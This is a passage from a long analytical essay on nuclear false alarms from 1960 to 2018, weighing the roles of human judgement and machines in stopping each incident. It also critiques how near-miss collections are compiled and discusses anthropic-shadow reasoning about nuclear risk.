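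NORAD then added software to catch the error if it came back. The error recurred on 6 June, while technicians were running the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the new software did not stop it. SAC's crews started their engines again. The National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD chronology, records that the Pentagon called a conference two minutes after the first false figures and closed it two minutes later. People who had seen the fault three days earlier dealt with it much faster this time.

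How close these alarms came to reaching the president depends on one telephone call, and sources disagree about its date. Robert Gates, a former White House aide and later defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Brzezinski got a call at three in the morning reporting some 250 Soviet missiles, and then another reporting 2,200. A third call cancelled the alarm a minute before Brzezinski meant to ring Carter. Gates blames exercise tapes, which points to November 1979, and the National Security Archive and Inter Press Service put the call in that month. Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, though the article's opening is almost word for word the same as Inter Press Service's.

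The call to Brzezinski fits the June alarm better than the 1979 one. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), puts the 1979 alarm at 8.50 in the morning, while the June alarm began at 2.30. The figure of 2,200 also looks as if it came from a chip that turned zeros into twos. But Gates's account, in which the call ended with Brzezinski "convinced we had to hit back", is hard to reconcile with Brown's statement that duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning. If both are right, officers at the command posts had doubts for several minutes before Brzezinski, who was about to wake the president, heard of them.

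On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews. According to Inter Press Service, the rocket looked like the start of an American nuclear attack on Russian radar screens. Russian planners had long feared that a single missile from a submarine might explode high above the country and blind its radars before the main strike.

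President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. David Hoffman, reporting for the *Washington Post* in 1998, described a real emergency, in which Yeltsin conferred with his military chiefs while radar crews tracked the rocket. After about eight minutes, it was clear that the rocket would land well outside Russia. Sceptics suspect that Yeltsin exaggerated, since the war in Chechnya was going badly and it helped him to appear in command. The launch and the lost notice are well established, but the briefcase story rests largely on Yeltsin's own word. If the sceptics are right, the alarm may have stopped with the officers on duty, and the incident is not evidence of how a president behaves with a few minutes to decide.

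### Alarms that people had to judge with little data

On 5 October 1960, the newly built radar at Thule in Greenland reported dozens of Soviet missiles. It had detected the Moon rising over Norway. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of each pulse, and an echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds, far longer than one from a missile. The designers had not programmed the computer to discard such late echoes, so it matched them to more recent pulses and calculated that the objects were thousands of kilometres away instead of hundreds of thousands.

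The recovery at Thule is harder to reconstruct. The National Security Archive's account, based on the official study *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning* (Wainstein, 1975), says only that people quickly understood the report to be false. Gulf News repeats a claim that NORAD went to its maximum alert level. In the best-known version, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader was. Nikita Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, and an attack that would kill him made little sense. The new radars gave about 15 minutes' warning at best, and no warning satellites existed yet to check them against.

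Khrushchev's whereabouts were a good reason for doubt, and they came from the newspapers. No sensor in the warning chain could have supplied them.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded at Serpukhov-15, the Soviet satellite bunker south of Moscow, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command. The system that raised it had been on duty for little more than a year. Forden and colleagues stress how tense that autumn was, with the United States preparing to put new medium-range missiles in Europe and a NATO exercise approaching. Podvig (2025) notes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the Soviet arsenal at its peak had thousands of warheads ready for use at short notice.

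The computer reported one missile from an American base and then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that five missiles were far too few for a first strike, that he distrusted a system that had been rushed into service, and that the operators watching the satellite's visible-light picture could see no missile. Radar could not yet confirm or refute the warning. In interviews he also cited a gut feeling and put his confidence at about fifty-fifty. The probable cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle that made it look like exhaust plumes.

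Nearly all of this comes from Petrov and a former commander, General Yury Votintsev, who disclosed the alarm in the 1990s. The Russian government has not published the bunker's records.

The main dispute is over what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported the attack as real. In popular accounts he was close to the last barrier to a nuclear launch. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) claims in its headline that he may have saved the world. Pavel Podvig thinks nobody would have launched anything on the basis of that alarm. Petrov commanded the satellite segment of the early-warning system and did not decide how to respond to a warning. Above him were the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, and only those at the very top could order a launch. Once the computer had classified a signal as a launch, the alarm went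 up the chain automatically, so Petrov could not have kept it to himself. He could add that he thought it was false, and he did.

Chatham House takes a position between the two, that a confirmed warning could have led to a "preliminary command", which would have readied the command system to carry a launch order without giving one. That would still have been dangerous, because it removes a safeguard when people are most frightened. Hoffman, in *The Dead Hand*, gives reasons to think the leadership was already frightened. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks before, and Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, was seriously ill and believed the United States might be planning a surprise attack. The former launch officer Bruce Blair thought leaders with only minutes to decide might well have chosen to retaliate.

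Podvig says Soviet practice did not allow a launch on satellite data alone. The layout of the system supports him, since the border radars would have shown an empty sky within minutes. In 1983 the leaders did not yet have their nuclear briefcases, so a decision would probably have taken longer than the radars needed. But Moscow has not published the rules then in force, and a leadership that feared losing its command posts in the first strike might have ignored them. If Petrov had reported an attack, the most likely result would have been a higher state of alert, called off once the radars showed nothing. His judgement was therefore probably one working check among several, so it is weaker evidence than the popular story implies, both for human reliability and for the claim that the Soviet system depended on one man.

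### Mistakes that began away from the sensors

In three of the incidents the warning sensors did nothing wrong, because the trouble started with a fence, a submarine and a drill.

Around midnight on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air-defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the perimeter fence for an intruder. The guard shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which was connected to alarms at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wrongly wired alarm sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots had been told that there would be no practice alerts during the crisis, so they believed that war had begun. Someone at Volk Field telephoned Duluth, learned of the mistake, and sent a car on to the runway to stop the aircraft as they began to move.

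The published account comes mainly from Sagan's research three decades later. For many years, almost no one knew about the false warnings during the crisis, according to the National Security Archive. The incident never entered the missile warning chain, and no senior commander had to judge it. The weapons were meant to shoot down bombers over North America, so the direct danger was a nuclear accident or an attack on friendly aircraft, and the risk of war was indirect.

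Two days later, the Soviet submarine B-59 came much closer to using a nuclear weapon, although how close is unclear. It was one of four submarines in the area, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. American ships were dropping practice depth charges to signal it to surface, a method President John F. Kennedy had discussed with his advisers. The crew faced extreme heat and failing equipment (National Security Archive, 2012), and the submarine's batteries were exhausted. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought the signals were an attack.

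One version comes from Vadim Orlov, who headed the radio-intercept team on board, and appears in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). In Orlov's account, Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready and shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all". He then controlled his anger, consulted a political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface. Savitsky himself made the decision in this version, without the vote or the veto by Arkhipov that are common in later retellings.

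Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, draws on interviews and documents from both sides and puts much less weight on one captain's temper. She concludes that unreliable communications and broken equipment might have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once in those weeks. If she is right, a calmer captain would have reduced the danger but not removed it, and the error that started the incident was partly technical.

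In 2012 Ryurik Ketov, who had commanded another of the four submarines, gave Savranskaya a different account of the night itself (National Security Archive, 2022). In his account, B-59 had already surfaced to charge its batteries when aircraft and searchlights startled Savitsky on the conning tower. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo, and in this version the recovery depended on both Arkhipov's good sense and the blocked stairway.

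Orlov was inside the boat and Ketov was on a different one, so neither saw the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did see it, but in his 1997 talk, translated as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he was trying to defend the navy's reputation against the press story. He described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead and firing more than 300 shells past the submarine. He said that a captain might have dived by instinct and then concluded that war had begun, and that after a couple of minutes "it became clear" the aircraft was not attacking. He left out his own part. The report the commanders drafted in December 1962 does not mention the incident. American deck logs confirm that the submarine surfaced that evening, but the evidence for the order to prepare the torpedo comes from memories that nobody made public until more than 30 years later.

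Hawaii's false alert of 13 January 2018 is much better documented. The state's emergency agency was running a missile drill during a shift change. According to the Federal Communications Commission's investigation that year, a supervisor pretending to be from the military's Pacific Command telephoned the warning officers and played a recording. It began and ended with an announcement that this was an exercise, but the middle included the sentence "This is not a drill". One officer said he had heard only that sentence and believed the attack was real. He chose the live alert from a menu and confirmed his choice when the software prompted him. At 8.07 a.m. people across the state received a phone alert telling them to take shelter from an incoming missile.

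State officials first said that somebody had pressed the wrong button, and much of the press repeated it. The two explanations call for different remedies. A confirmation box might catch a slip of the hand, but it would not stop an officer who believes that missiles are coming. A second person who had to approve the alert might have caught either mistake, but the agency did not require one.

Pacific Command, whose sensors had detected nothing, confirmed within minutes that there was no missile. The agency still took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones, because it had no message ready for a false alarm and its staff were unsure whether they needed federal permission. A missile from North Korea would have arrived in about 20 minutes. The alert barely qualifies as a near miss because it never entered the nuclear chain of command, but it frightened more than a million people and shows how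 slowly an organisation can correct an error it knows it has made.

### The two steps classified

The table uses the same definitions for all eight near misses. Where accounts conflict, it gives the better-supported version or marks the point as unresolved.

| Incident | Initiating error | Recovery | Time | How far it went | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Technical: computer mistook the Moon for missiles | Human: officers doubted the report | At most about 15 minutes' warning | NORAD headquarters | Fair on the cause, thin on the recovery |
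| Volk Field, 1962 | Mixed: guard's mistake and faulty wiring | Human: telephone call and a car | Minutes | One air base | Thin: mainly one historian |
| B-59, 1962 | Human: captain took signals for an attack | Human: captain, Arkhipov or both | Minutes | The captain, who had the weapon on board | Contested late recollections |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Unresolved: human, technical or both | Mixed: people checked the sensors | Under 6 minutes | Threat assessment conference | Strong on the response, weak on the cause |
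| NORAD, June 1980 | Technical: faulty chip | Mixed: people checked the sensors | 32 minutes on 3 June | Threat assessment conference, perhaps Brzezinski | Strong |
| Serpukhov-15, 1983 | Technical: satellite system misread sunlight | Human: Petrov's judgement | A few minutes before radar could help | Petrov's superiors | Participants' memories |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Human: notice not passed on | Mixed: people followed the radar track | About 8 minutes | The president, by his own account | Strong on the launch, weak on the leadership |
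| Hawaii, 2018 | Human: officer believed a drill | Mixed: people relied on military sensors | 38 minutes | The public | Strong |

People made the initiating error in three of the eight incidents and machines in three, while one was mixed and one is unresolved. People stopped four of the incidents, and people and devices together stopped the other four, so no device stopped an incident unaided.

Neither count compares people and machines fairly. With one exception, the machines in these systems had no authority to cancel an alarm, so they could hardly have been credited with doing so. The exception was the software that NORAD installed in June 1980, which failed at its first test. An alarm that a device had quietly filtered out would also probably not have made the news. People contributed to all eight recoveries partly because the designers had given that job only to people.

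Engineering also contributed a good deal to the mixed recoveries. In 1979 the officers at SAC and the Pentagon judged correctly because they had direct lines from the sensors to their desks. Without those lines, they would have had only the false picture to go on. Brown told Carter that both the duplicate warning paths and the people deserved credit. An evaluator who recorded the case as a success for human judgement alone would be crediting the crews with what the equipment contributed.

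The June 1980 alarm can be classed as a machine error, a human error and a human success. The engineers who traced it considered it a machine error, although the suspect chip never failed again in tests, which surprised Carter. The GAO auditors, who thought the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", attributed the alarms of 1979 and 1980 to procedural errors and missing software checks on outgoing warnings. These are human failings, by staff on duty and by the system's designers respectively. Hart and Goldwater examined the same night, found that "the human part correctly evaluated it", and denied that the country had been close to nuclear war.

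All three descriptions are accurate, because each applies to a different step. Hart and Goldwater noticed an air of confusion after the officers had decided that the data were false, and still questioned whether the crews could have handled a genuine attack that arrived just after some stray data. Brown had the same worry, and told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause a real one "to be ignored". Sagan worried instead that a crew might overreact to a false alarm. He saw the success as depending on that night's conditions as well as on the crew, because the same officers might have been jumpier and sent the bombers into the air if the false display had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

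### What an automated decider would have needed to know

Lin argued that an AI system combining all the sensor data would have treated the simulated attack of November 1979 as real. Brown's report suggests otherwise, because the false data entered at NORAD's computers, downstream of the sensors, which correctly continued to show no attack. An automated decision system that received only NORAD's processed warning would have had no evidence against an attack, but one that also received the satellite and radar feeds would have had the evidence that the officers used.

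Software would also have needed to know that the sensors were working, since a broken radar shows no missiles either. That information was available too, and Brown specifically says that the satellites and radars were operating normally. The resulting rule is that if the display shows missiles and working sensors show none, the display should not be trusted. After June 1980, SAC told its duty officer to make nearly that comparison, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. Software could quickly apply the same rule, so the 1979 case is poor evidence that only a person could have got it right.

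Events came closer to what Lin feared four months later, when tests on two successive days in March 1980 sent out simulated data as real from the sensor end of the system. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both. On 5 March, a software error led the computer at a new radar site in California to match a simulated target to a real one. On 6 March, a satellite ground station in Australia sent test data as live because a switch was in the wrong position. This was a human error, but two Pentagon memos written on the same day disagree about whose. One blames the operator in Australia who set the switch, and the other blames an operator in the United States who gave Australia the wrong instruction.

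Checking the display against that one sensor would not have exposed either error, because both errors came from the sensor site itself. NORAD's staff recognised both errors immediately because they knew that tests were under way. A general was monitoring each test, and before the second the participants had received 72 hours' notice and opened a voice line. An automated decider would have needed the test schedule, or a second kind of sensor to compare with the first. Supplying the schedule would have been easy, but somebody would have had to think of it. In a memo about two occasions on which test data had slipped through, the Pentagon's research chief had just written that the new procedures precluded false alerts.

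Petrov's alarm would have been much harder for a machine to judge, since the false signal came from the satellites themselves and no other kind of sensor could yet check it. To explain the signal, an automated system would have needed to know that sunlight on high cloud, seen at that angle, could look like a missile's plume. The positions of the Sun and the satellite were known, so a computer could have calculated the risk of glare, but nobody had programmed it to. A system that learned from past data would have had little to learn from, because the satellites had only recently gone on duty. Petrov knew that the warning system was raw and unreliable, and some engineers may have had this in their files, but the computer rated the alarm as reliable.

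A much simpler machine could still have reached the right answer by following a rule to wait for radar confirmation. It would have needed no information about clouds, because the radars would have shown no missiles. But waiting takes several minutes out of a flight time of about half an hour, and a leadership that expects its command posts to be the first targets may refuse to wait. The rule would also have been useless in the case of the Norwegian rocket, where radar raised the alarm.

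Petrov's other argument, that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, could be written as a line of code, but it is an assumption about the enemy's plans that the sensors cannot confirm. In 1995 Russian officers had the opposite worry, that one missile might be the start of an attack, because a blinding strike needs only one. A machine using Petrov's rule would have correctly dismissed the Norwegian rocket at once, but it would have dismissed a real blinding strike just as quickly.

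## How lists of near misses are compiled and what they omit

Nearly every collection of near misses includes Petrov's alarm and the faulty chip of 1980. The collections differ a good deal in their less famous cases, because each compiler has to decide what counts as a near miss. That decision can determine in advance what a collection seems to show about people and machines.

### Rules of entry

Many of the cases later writers use come from Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*. Sagan was testing two theories about dangerous technology. According to one, good organisation and plenty of backups can make it very safe. According to the other, the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, complex systems sooner or later fail in ways that nobody foresaw. American nuclear forces seemed to support the first theory, so Sagan looked for hidden failures where the second predicted them,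 such as during the Cuban missile crisis alert. He searched archives, filed freedom-of-information requests and interviewed people who had served. The bear at Duluth is one of the cases he found. He thought there were probably many more, since these had been so hard to uncover.

Three later collections cover more countries. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), written for the London institute Chatham House, describes cases of near nuclear use. *"On the brink"—really?* (2017), by the French security analyst Bruno Tertrais, sceptically examines claims of near use. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) collects incidents to help estimate how likely nuclear war is.

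| Collection | Size | What gets in | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | 13 cases | Near use of nuclear weapons through misjudgement or misperception | The world was lucky |
| Tertrais | 37 alleged crises, 12 technical incidents | Events that people have described as close calls | None came very close, and people were mostly careful |
| Baum and colleagues | 60 incidents | Anything that might have turned into nuclear war | None given |

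Lewis and colleagues wanted to know how human judgement had prevented nuclear use. They left out accidents with the weapons themselves. They also left out the Berlin crisis of 1961, because they thought each side had escalated as a deliberate hedge and not through misperception. That rule is hard to apply consistently, since they list conflict escalation as at least part of the cause in five of their 13 cases, including the fighting between India and Pakistan in 1999.

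Only four of the 13 cases (1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995) began with an alarm from a missile warning system. The other nine concern leaders, generals and spies. In one, a British officer correctly judged that a telephone warning, apparently from a Western agent in Moscow, was fake. An evaluator seeking a human baseline for sensor operators could therefore use four cases at most. Academics have a similar difficulty with nuclear crises in general. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (Texas National Security Review, 2019) observes that scholars treat them as a group with a shared logic but disagree about what that logic is.

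The reasoning behind the Chatham House list is also somewhat circular. Lewis and colleagues chose cases partly to show the role of prudent judgement, then found that individual decisions had "saved the day". That may well be true of those cases. But an alarm that a device cancelled before anyone had to judge it would never have qualified, so the list cannot show how often human judgement is what stops an incident.

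Tertrais's collection has the opposite weakness. If a compiler includes every event that somebody has called a close call, many will be weak claims, and each weak claim adds a case in which people behaved carefully because there was little for them to get wrong. If people had behaved recklessly in, hypothetically, three incidents, that would be 6% of 49 events but 23% of 13.

The same action by the same officer can be described as "lucky" or "careful". Calling the outcome lucky implies that someone else on duty might well have acted differently, while crediting people's care implies that most of their colleagues would have done the same. Neither collection can settle which is right, because neither can show what others would have done. The historian Francis Gavin leans towards Tertrais's view, suggesting in *How Dangerous?* (2020) that the last real threat of thermonuclear war was arguably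 the Cuban missile crisis. Benoît Pelopidas, one of Lewis's co-authors, argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* that overconfidence in people's control of nuclear weapons is itself a danger.

Baum and colleagues cite Lewis and Tertrais as opposite extremes in this dispute and decline to score how close any incident came to nuclear war. Their total of 60 should be read with care. It includes the Second World War, which was the only actual nuclear war; the Falklands War, because British ships sailed with nuclear depth charges aboard; and terrorist groups' attempts to obtain a bomb. They admit that they searched more thoroughly for some kinds of incident than for others, and that they probably found a larger share of American incidents than of those elsewhere.

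Baum and colleagues drew on ten earlier surveys, among them Sagan's, Lewis's and Tertrais's. An incident that appears in four collections may therefore rest on a single original source, and all four can repeat that source's mistakes. Baum and colleagues class the alarm of November 1979 as human error by a technician who loaded a training tape, although NORAD's investigators never established whether a person or a computer was at fault. Anyone who used their list to compare human and technical errors would count this alarm as a human error.

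### Who benefits from the gaps

Secrecy hides more incidents in some countries than in others. Of the 13 Chatham House cases, six involve the Soviet Union or Russia, four the United States and none China. Lewis and colleagues warn against reading China's absence as a sign of safety. They note that American officials tried to reach Beijing by hotline after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a mid-air collision in 2001, and failed both times. They also stress that openness makes a country look worse, and credit Britain and the United States for releasing more than others. Waiting for the archives to open may not help much, because officials sometimes reclassify documents they have already released.

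Secrecy probably makes people look better relative to machines, though this effect is less obvious. American investigators published reports on chips, test software and switches. Moscow has released little such material, so the outside world has learned of Soviet incidents mainly from participants, who describe what they and their colleagues did. Even the American assessments may miss some human error. In *A Perfect Record*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Rowan suggests that official estimates of nuclear risk may not adequately account for human error, and notes that the public has little information to check them against.

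Memoirs and interviews favour rescuers more directly, because an officer who stopped a false alarm has more reason to talk about it than whoever caused it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative presents Petrov's story, *The Man Who Saved the World*, in a collection called "Heroes and Hiccups". Petrov received no official reward. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2019) reports his explanation that if he had been honoured, "someone would have had to take the rap" for the fault. An army that hides its mistakes therefore also hides its rescuers, whose actions become known only when they retire and talk about them.

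The rescuers who become famous may also be unusual. Petrov was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his working time tuning the warning software. He took regular 12-hour shifts in the bunker to keep up with how the system behaved. Lewis and colleagues think his scientific background let him analyse the data in a way that ordinary operators could not have. If they are right, his decision is poor evidence of what a typical operator would do, even though he was doing that operator's job.

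People rarely write memoirs about false alarms that were caught routinely. According to Russia Matters, engineers rewrote the program after the 1983 alarm to filter out reflected sunlight more effectively. If the new filter worked, it may since have discarded many harmless reflections that no historian has heard of.

An invented example shows how much this could distort the picture. In one year a warning system receives 10,000 unusual signals. Software discards 9,900, operators dismiss 99 within seconds, and a senior officer dismisses the last one after ten tense minutes. Only the last gets into a book, and its readers conclude that people stop false alarms and machines do not, although the software stopped 99% of them. The book also leaves out the 99 that the operators dismissed. But the 99% figure would overstate the software's ability, because the software had the easy cases and nobody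 could tell whether it would also have discarded the signal from a real missile.

A compiler's purpose affects the selection even when every case is genuine. The Swiss and Austrian governments supported the Chatham House report, which is part of an international effort to draw attention to the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* introduces its examples as showing "how close we've come". In a later study, Chatham House researchers picked three incidents (Petrov's alarm, NATO's Able Archer exercise of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket) to illustrate uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decisions. Choosing cases this way is reasonable for explaining a problem, but it doesn't provide a sound basis for calculating a success rate.

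Lists compiled to show danger leave out uneventful days, so they exaggerate how often people and machines fail. Whether they make people look good depends on whether the reader focuses on the failure or on the human judgement that contained it. A commentary in The Washington Post (2025) cites near misses as proof that "Humans are imperfect" and that mishaps will continue, while Lewis and colleagues use similar incidents to show the value of human judgement.

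Writers who use the old incidents to warn about AI add another distortion by attributing the faults of 1980s equipment to today's software. Blank (2021), in *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War*, tells the Pentagon to learn from RYAN, a Soviet program of the 1980s that tried to calculate the relative power of the two superpowers. He argues that the world came near to accidental war in 1983 largely because the Soviet Union relied on software whose predictions rested on false assumptions. This is a fair warning about trusting forecasts, but people chose the assumptions, and RYAN's record cannot show how often a current AI system would err. An article for the World Economic Forum (2018) similarly uses the Petrov incident to introduce the danger that AI could make nuclear war more likely.

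It would be just as unfair to test a new AI system against the performance of the crews on duty during the 1979 and 1980 alarms, because they had older sensors and worked before the Air Force tightened its procedures in response to those alarms. The human baseline for a system entering service now is a crew with today's equipment and rules.

### One alarm, filed as an AI incident

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Its editors list Petrov's alarm as Incident 27. They identify the technology as image recognition and class the event as a near miss, although the page opens with the allegation that the Soviet Union deployed an AI system "which harmed All Life on Earth". They suggest technical causes including noisy data, a limited dataset and a failure to generalise, which means performing badly on cases unlike those a system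 has learned from.

Those terms describe systems that learn from examples. Soviet warning software of the early 1980s almost certainly followed rules that programmers had written, so it could not have failed to generalise in that sense. Some specialists, including the participants in the 2025 workshop on nuclear command, do count such software as AI. Anyone who adopts that definition must also count the software's successes, including every harmless signal it correctly ignored, but the database contains only incidents.

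The editors attached 27 press reports to the entry, mostly obituaries and anniversary articles praising Petrov. People can therefore use the page to support several arguments. An opponent of AI can cite an AI system that nearly started a nuclear war, and a defender of human oversight can cite the man who prevented it. A developer can cite the listed technical causes and promise a larger dataset.

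The entry also overstates Petrov's authority by explaining why he did not "call for a counterstrike", as if that had been his decision. The database is inconsistent about when the story first became public, since the entry gives 1998 but the attached Russia Matters article says that Petrov's former commander revealed it in the early 1990s. A user who took one line from the entry would get a clear case of machine failure and human rescue, with both exaggerated.

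### Would a failure have left a record?

Apart from the Second World War, every incident in these collections ended without nuclear war. If one had led to a general war, perhaps nobody would now be compiling lists. Some researchers conclude for this reason that a peaceful record makes the danger look smaller than it was.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) develops the argument about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. People can find traces only of disasters that left somebody alive to look. The paper calls the histories that nobody could observe the "anthropic shadow" and argues that ignoring them leads people to underestimate the risk. The EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow* entry attributes the error to estimates that implicitly take the existence of observers for granted.

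The arithmetic is short. Let P be the chance of a disaster in any one century and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Then, among possible worlds that still have people in them at the end of the century,

share that had a disaster = (P × Q) / (1 − P + P × Q)

If P is 10% and Q is 50%, about 5.3% of survivors would find a disaster in their past, roughly half the true probability. If Q is zero, survivors never find one, however large P is. In that case, Ćirković and his colleagues hold, history is no guide to the risk.

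Thomas (2024) rejects the conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Thomas accepts that survivors see fewer disasters than the true rate would suggest, but argues that survival is itself evidence that the rate is low. Suppose that the geological record covers 100 centuries and shows five disasters, each of which humanity had a 50% chance of surviving. The simple estimate of P, the chance of a disaster in a given century, is 5%. Correcting for the anthropic shadow would raise it to about 9.5%, because at that rate survivors would typically find five disasters. But humanity would have had less than a 1% chance of lasting all 100 centuries if P were 9.5%, compared with 8% if P were 5%, so its survival counts against the higher figure.

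In Thomas's model the two effects cancel. The chance of surviving *n* centuries in which *k* disasters occur is proportional to

P^*k* × (1 − P)^(*n* − *k*) × Q^*k*

The last factor does not contain P, so it does not affect how different values of P compare. The rest is the formula for the probability of *k* heads in *n* coin tosses, so the best estimate of P is *k*/*n*.

The disagreement is about whether people may treat their own survival as evidence. Thomas says they should reason from all the evidence they have, whether or not they could have had different evidence. Defenders of the anthropic shadow will answer that observers were bound to find a past without extinction, whatever the true risk.

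It may not be necessary to settle this for nuclear war. Even a very large war would probably have left survivors, who would have known about it. So the absence of a nuclear war since 1945 is an ordinary observation that could have come out differently. Even by the reasoning of Ćirković and colleagues, the correction should be small for a war that spared most of humanity, but it grows with the number of people the war would have killed or prevented from being born. Baum and colleagues make this point about their readers, most of whom would not be around after a large enough war, and they take it as a reason to put the risk somewhat higher than history suggests.

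A war could also have destroyed the evidence of its own cause. If the false display of June 1980 had led to a nuclear exchange, survivors might not have known that it began with the failure of a 46-cent chip, and they might have blamed their leaders instead.

Thomas's example assumes that Q is known. With near misses, the chance that an incident will end safely is in dispute, and each safe ending is some evidence that the chance is high. If each of Lewis's 13 cases had independently carried a 50% chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been 1 in 8,192. If each had carried a 5% chance, the odds of avoiding war would have been about even. The absence of nuclear war therefore makes it very hard to believe that the world has repeatedly survived 50% risks, but it is quite compatible with a 5% risk in each case, which no government would knowingly accept.

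The more serious survivorship problem lies in how compilers choose their cases. In one of Thomas's examples, a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns almost nothing about the diet, because they were chosen for having lived so long. If the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet and all of them had reached 100, that would be impressive. Thomas considers the years since 1945 more like the young people, because nobody picked that history for its ending. A list of officers chosen because they averted disaster is like the centenarians. An evaluator can therefore treat the absence of nuclear war as some evidence about the whole system of people, machines and political restraint, but cannot use such a list to estimate how reliable officers are.

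### Repairing the record

Compilers could avoid choosing cases to suit a conclusion by setting the rule for inclusion before they search. One rule would include every warning that led to a threat assessment conference or its foreign equivalent, whatever the cause and whoever stopped it. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 would qualify, but the bear at Duluth and the submarine B-59 would not. Two researchers with the opposing views of Lewis and Tertrais would then have to argue about the same incidents, though any list would still omit those that governments have kept secret. The rule should also require the compiler to record the date and type of equipment, so that nobody later counts a satellite program from 1983 as a failure of modern AI.

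A complete log from one period would include the errors that were routinely caught. It would also record exposure, which is needed to calculate an error rate and is missing from all the collections. Published American counts of warning conferences from around 1980 come closest to such a log. Airlines are much further ahead because, as Lewis and colleagues note, they study accidents in depth and publish what they learn. A log used to compare people with machines would have to include the signals that software discarded as well as those that reached an operator. Even then, it would cover only one country's crews and equipment, and a log from quiet years would be little help in predicting how the same crews would behave in a crisis. Scouras, an analyst of nuclear risk, calls historical cases the essential foundation for any assessment but thinks that no single method is enough.

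Grading the evidence would deal with errors that are copied from one list to another. Baum and colleagues give two examples. Reports that a Soviet submarine carried nuclear weapons into the Bay of Bengal in 1971 seem to have come from confusion over the term "nuclear submarine", which can simply mean one with a reactor. According to an early account of the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, authorised the assembly of 13 nuclear weapons for use against Egypt and Syria. According to later eyewitness testimony, the defence minister proposed only a demonstration on an unoccupied site, and Meir refused. A compiler could grade each claim by whether it rests on a document from the time, a participant's memory or a retelling, with separate grades for the incident's cause and the recovery from it.

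Strict grading would exclude many incidents in countries that release no documents, so an even larger share of the record would be American. Compilers could instead keep the cases with weaker evidence and do each count with and without them. If people outperform machines only when the memoirs are included, the evaluator will know that this advantage depends on the rescuers' own accounts.

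## Alarm counts, staff reliability records and probability models

Hart and Goldwater published the American log of warning conferences for January 1979 to June 1980 in their Senate report. It lists 3,703 routine conferences and 147 more serious ones. Writers often call these "alerts", which is misleading because the great majority had nothing to do with a suspected attack.

### What each conference meant

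The lowest level was the missile display conference, a call between duty officers at NORAD, SAC, the Pentagon and the Pentagon's alternate command post in Maryland. *Defensive Watch* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1985) makes the procedure sound routine. After sensors detect a launch, NORAD's command director contacts the sensor sites while the Pentagon opens the conference. The director then quickly tells everyone on the call whether North America is in danger.

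Officers held 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979, about four a day, and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, about 12 a day. Some were held because sensors had detected heat like a rocket engine's, which other things in the atmosphere and on the ground also give off. Others were held only because technicians had moved or reconfigured a sensor and expected odd readings. The more serious display conferences dealt with possible threats to North America. There were 78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980, or about one every four days over the 18 months.

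If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, the next step was a threat assessment conference. It brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order first steps to protect the forces. Hart and Goldwater list four such conferences. Two followed the NORAD alarms of November 1979 and 3 June 1980. Another was held in October 1979, after a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, mistook a falling rocket body for a missile. The fourth was held in March 1980, after a Soviet crew fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands in training and one appeared at first to be on a path that could end in the United States.

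Nobody had ever called the next level up, the missile attack conference that includes the president.

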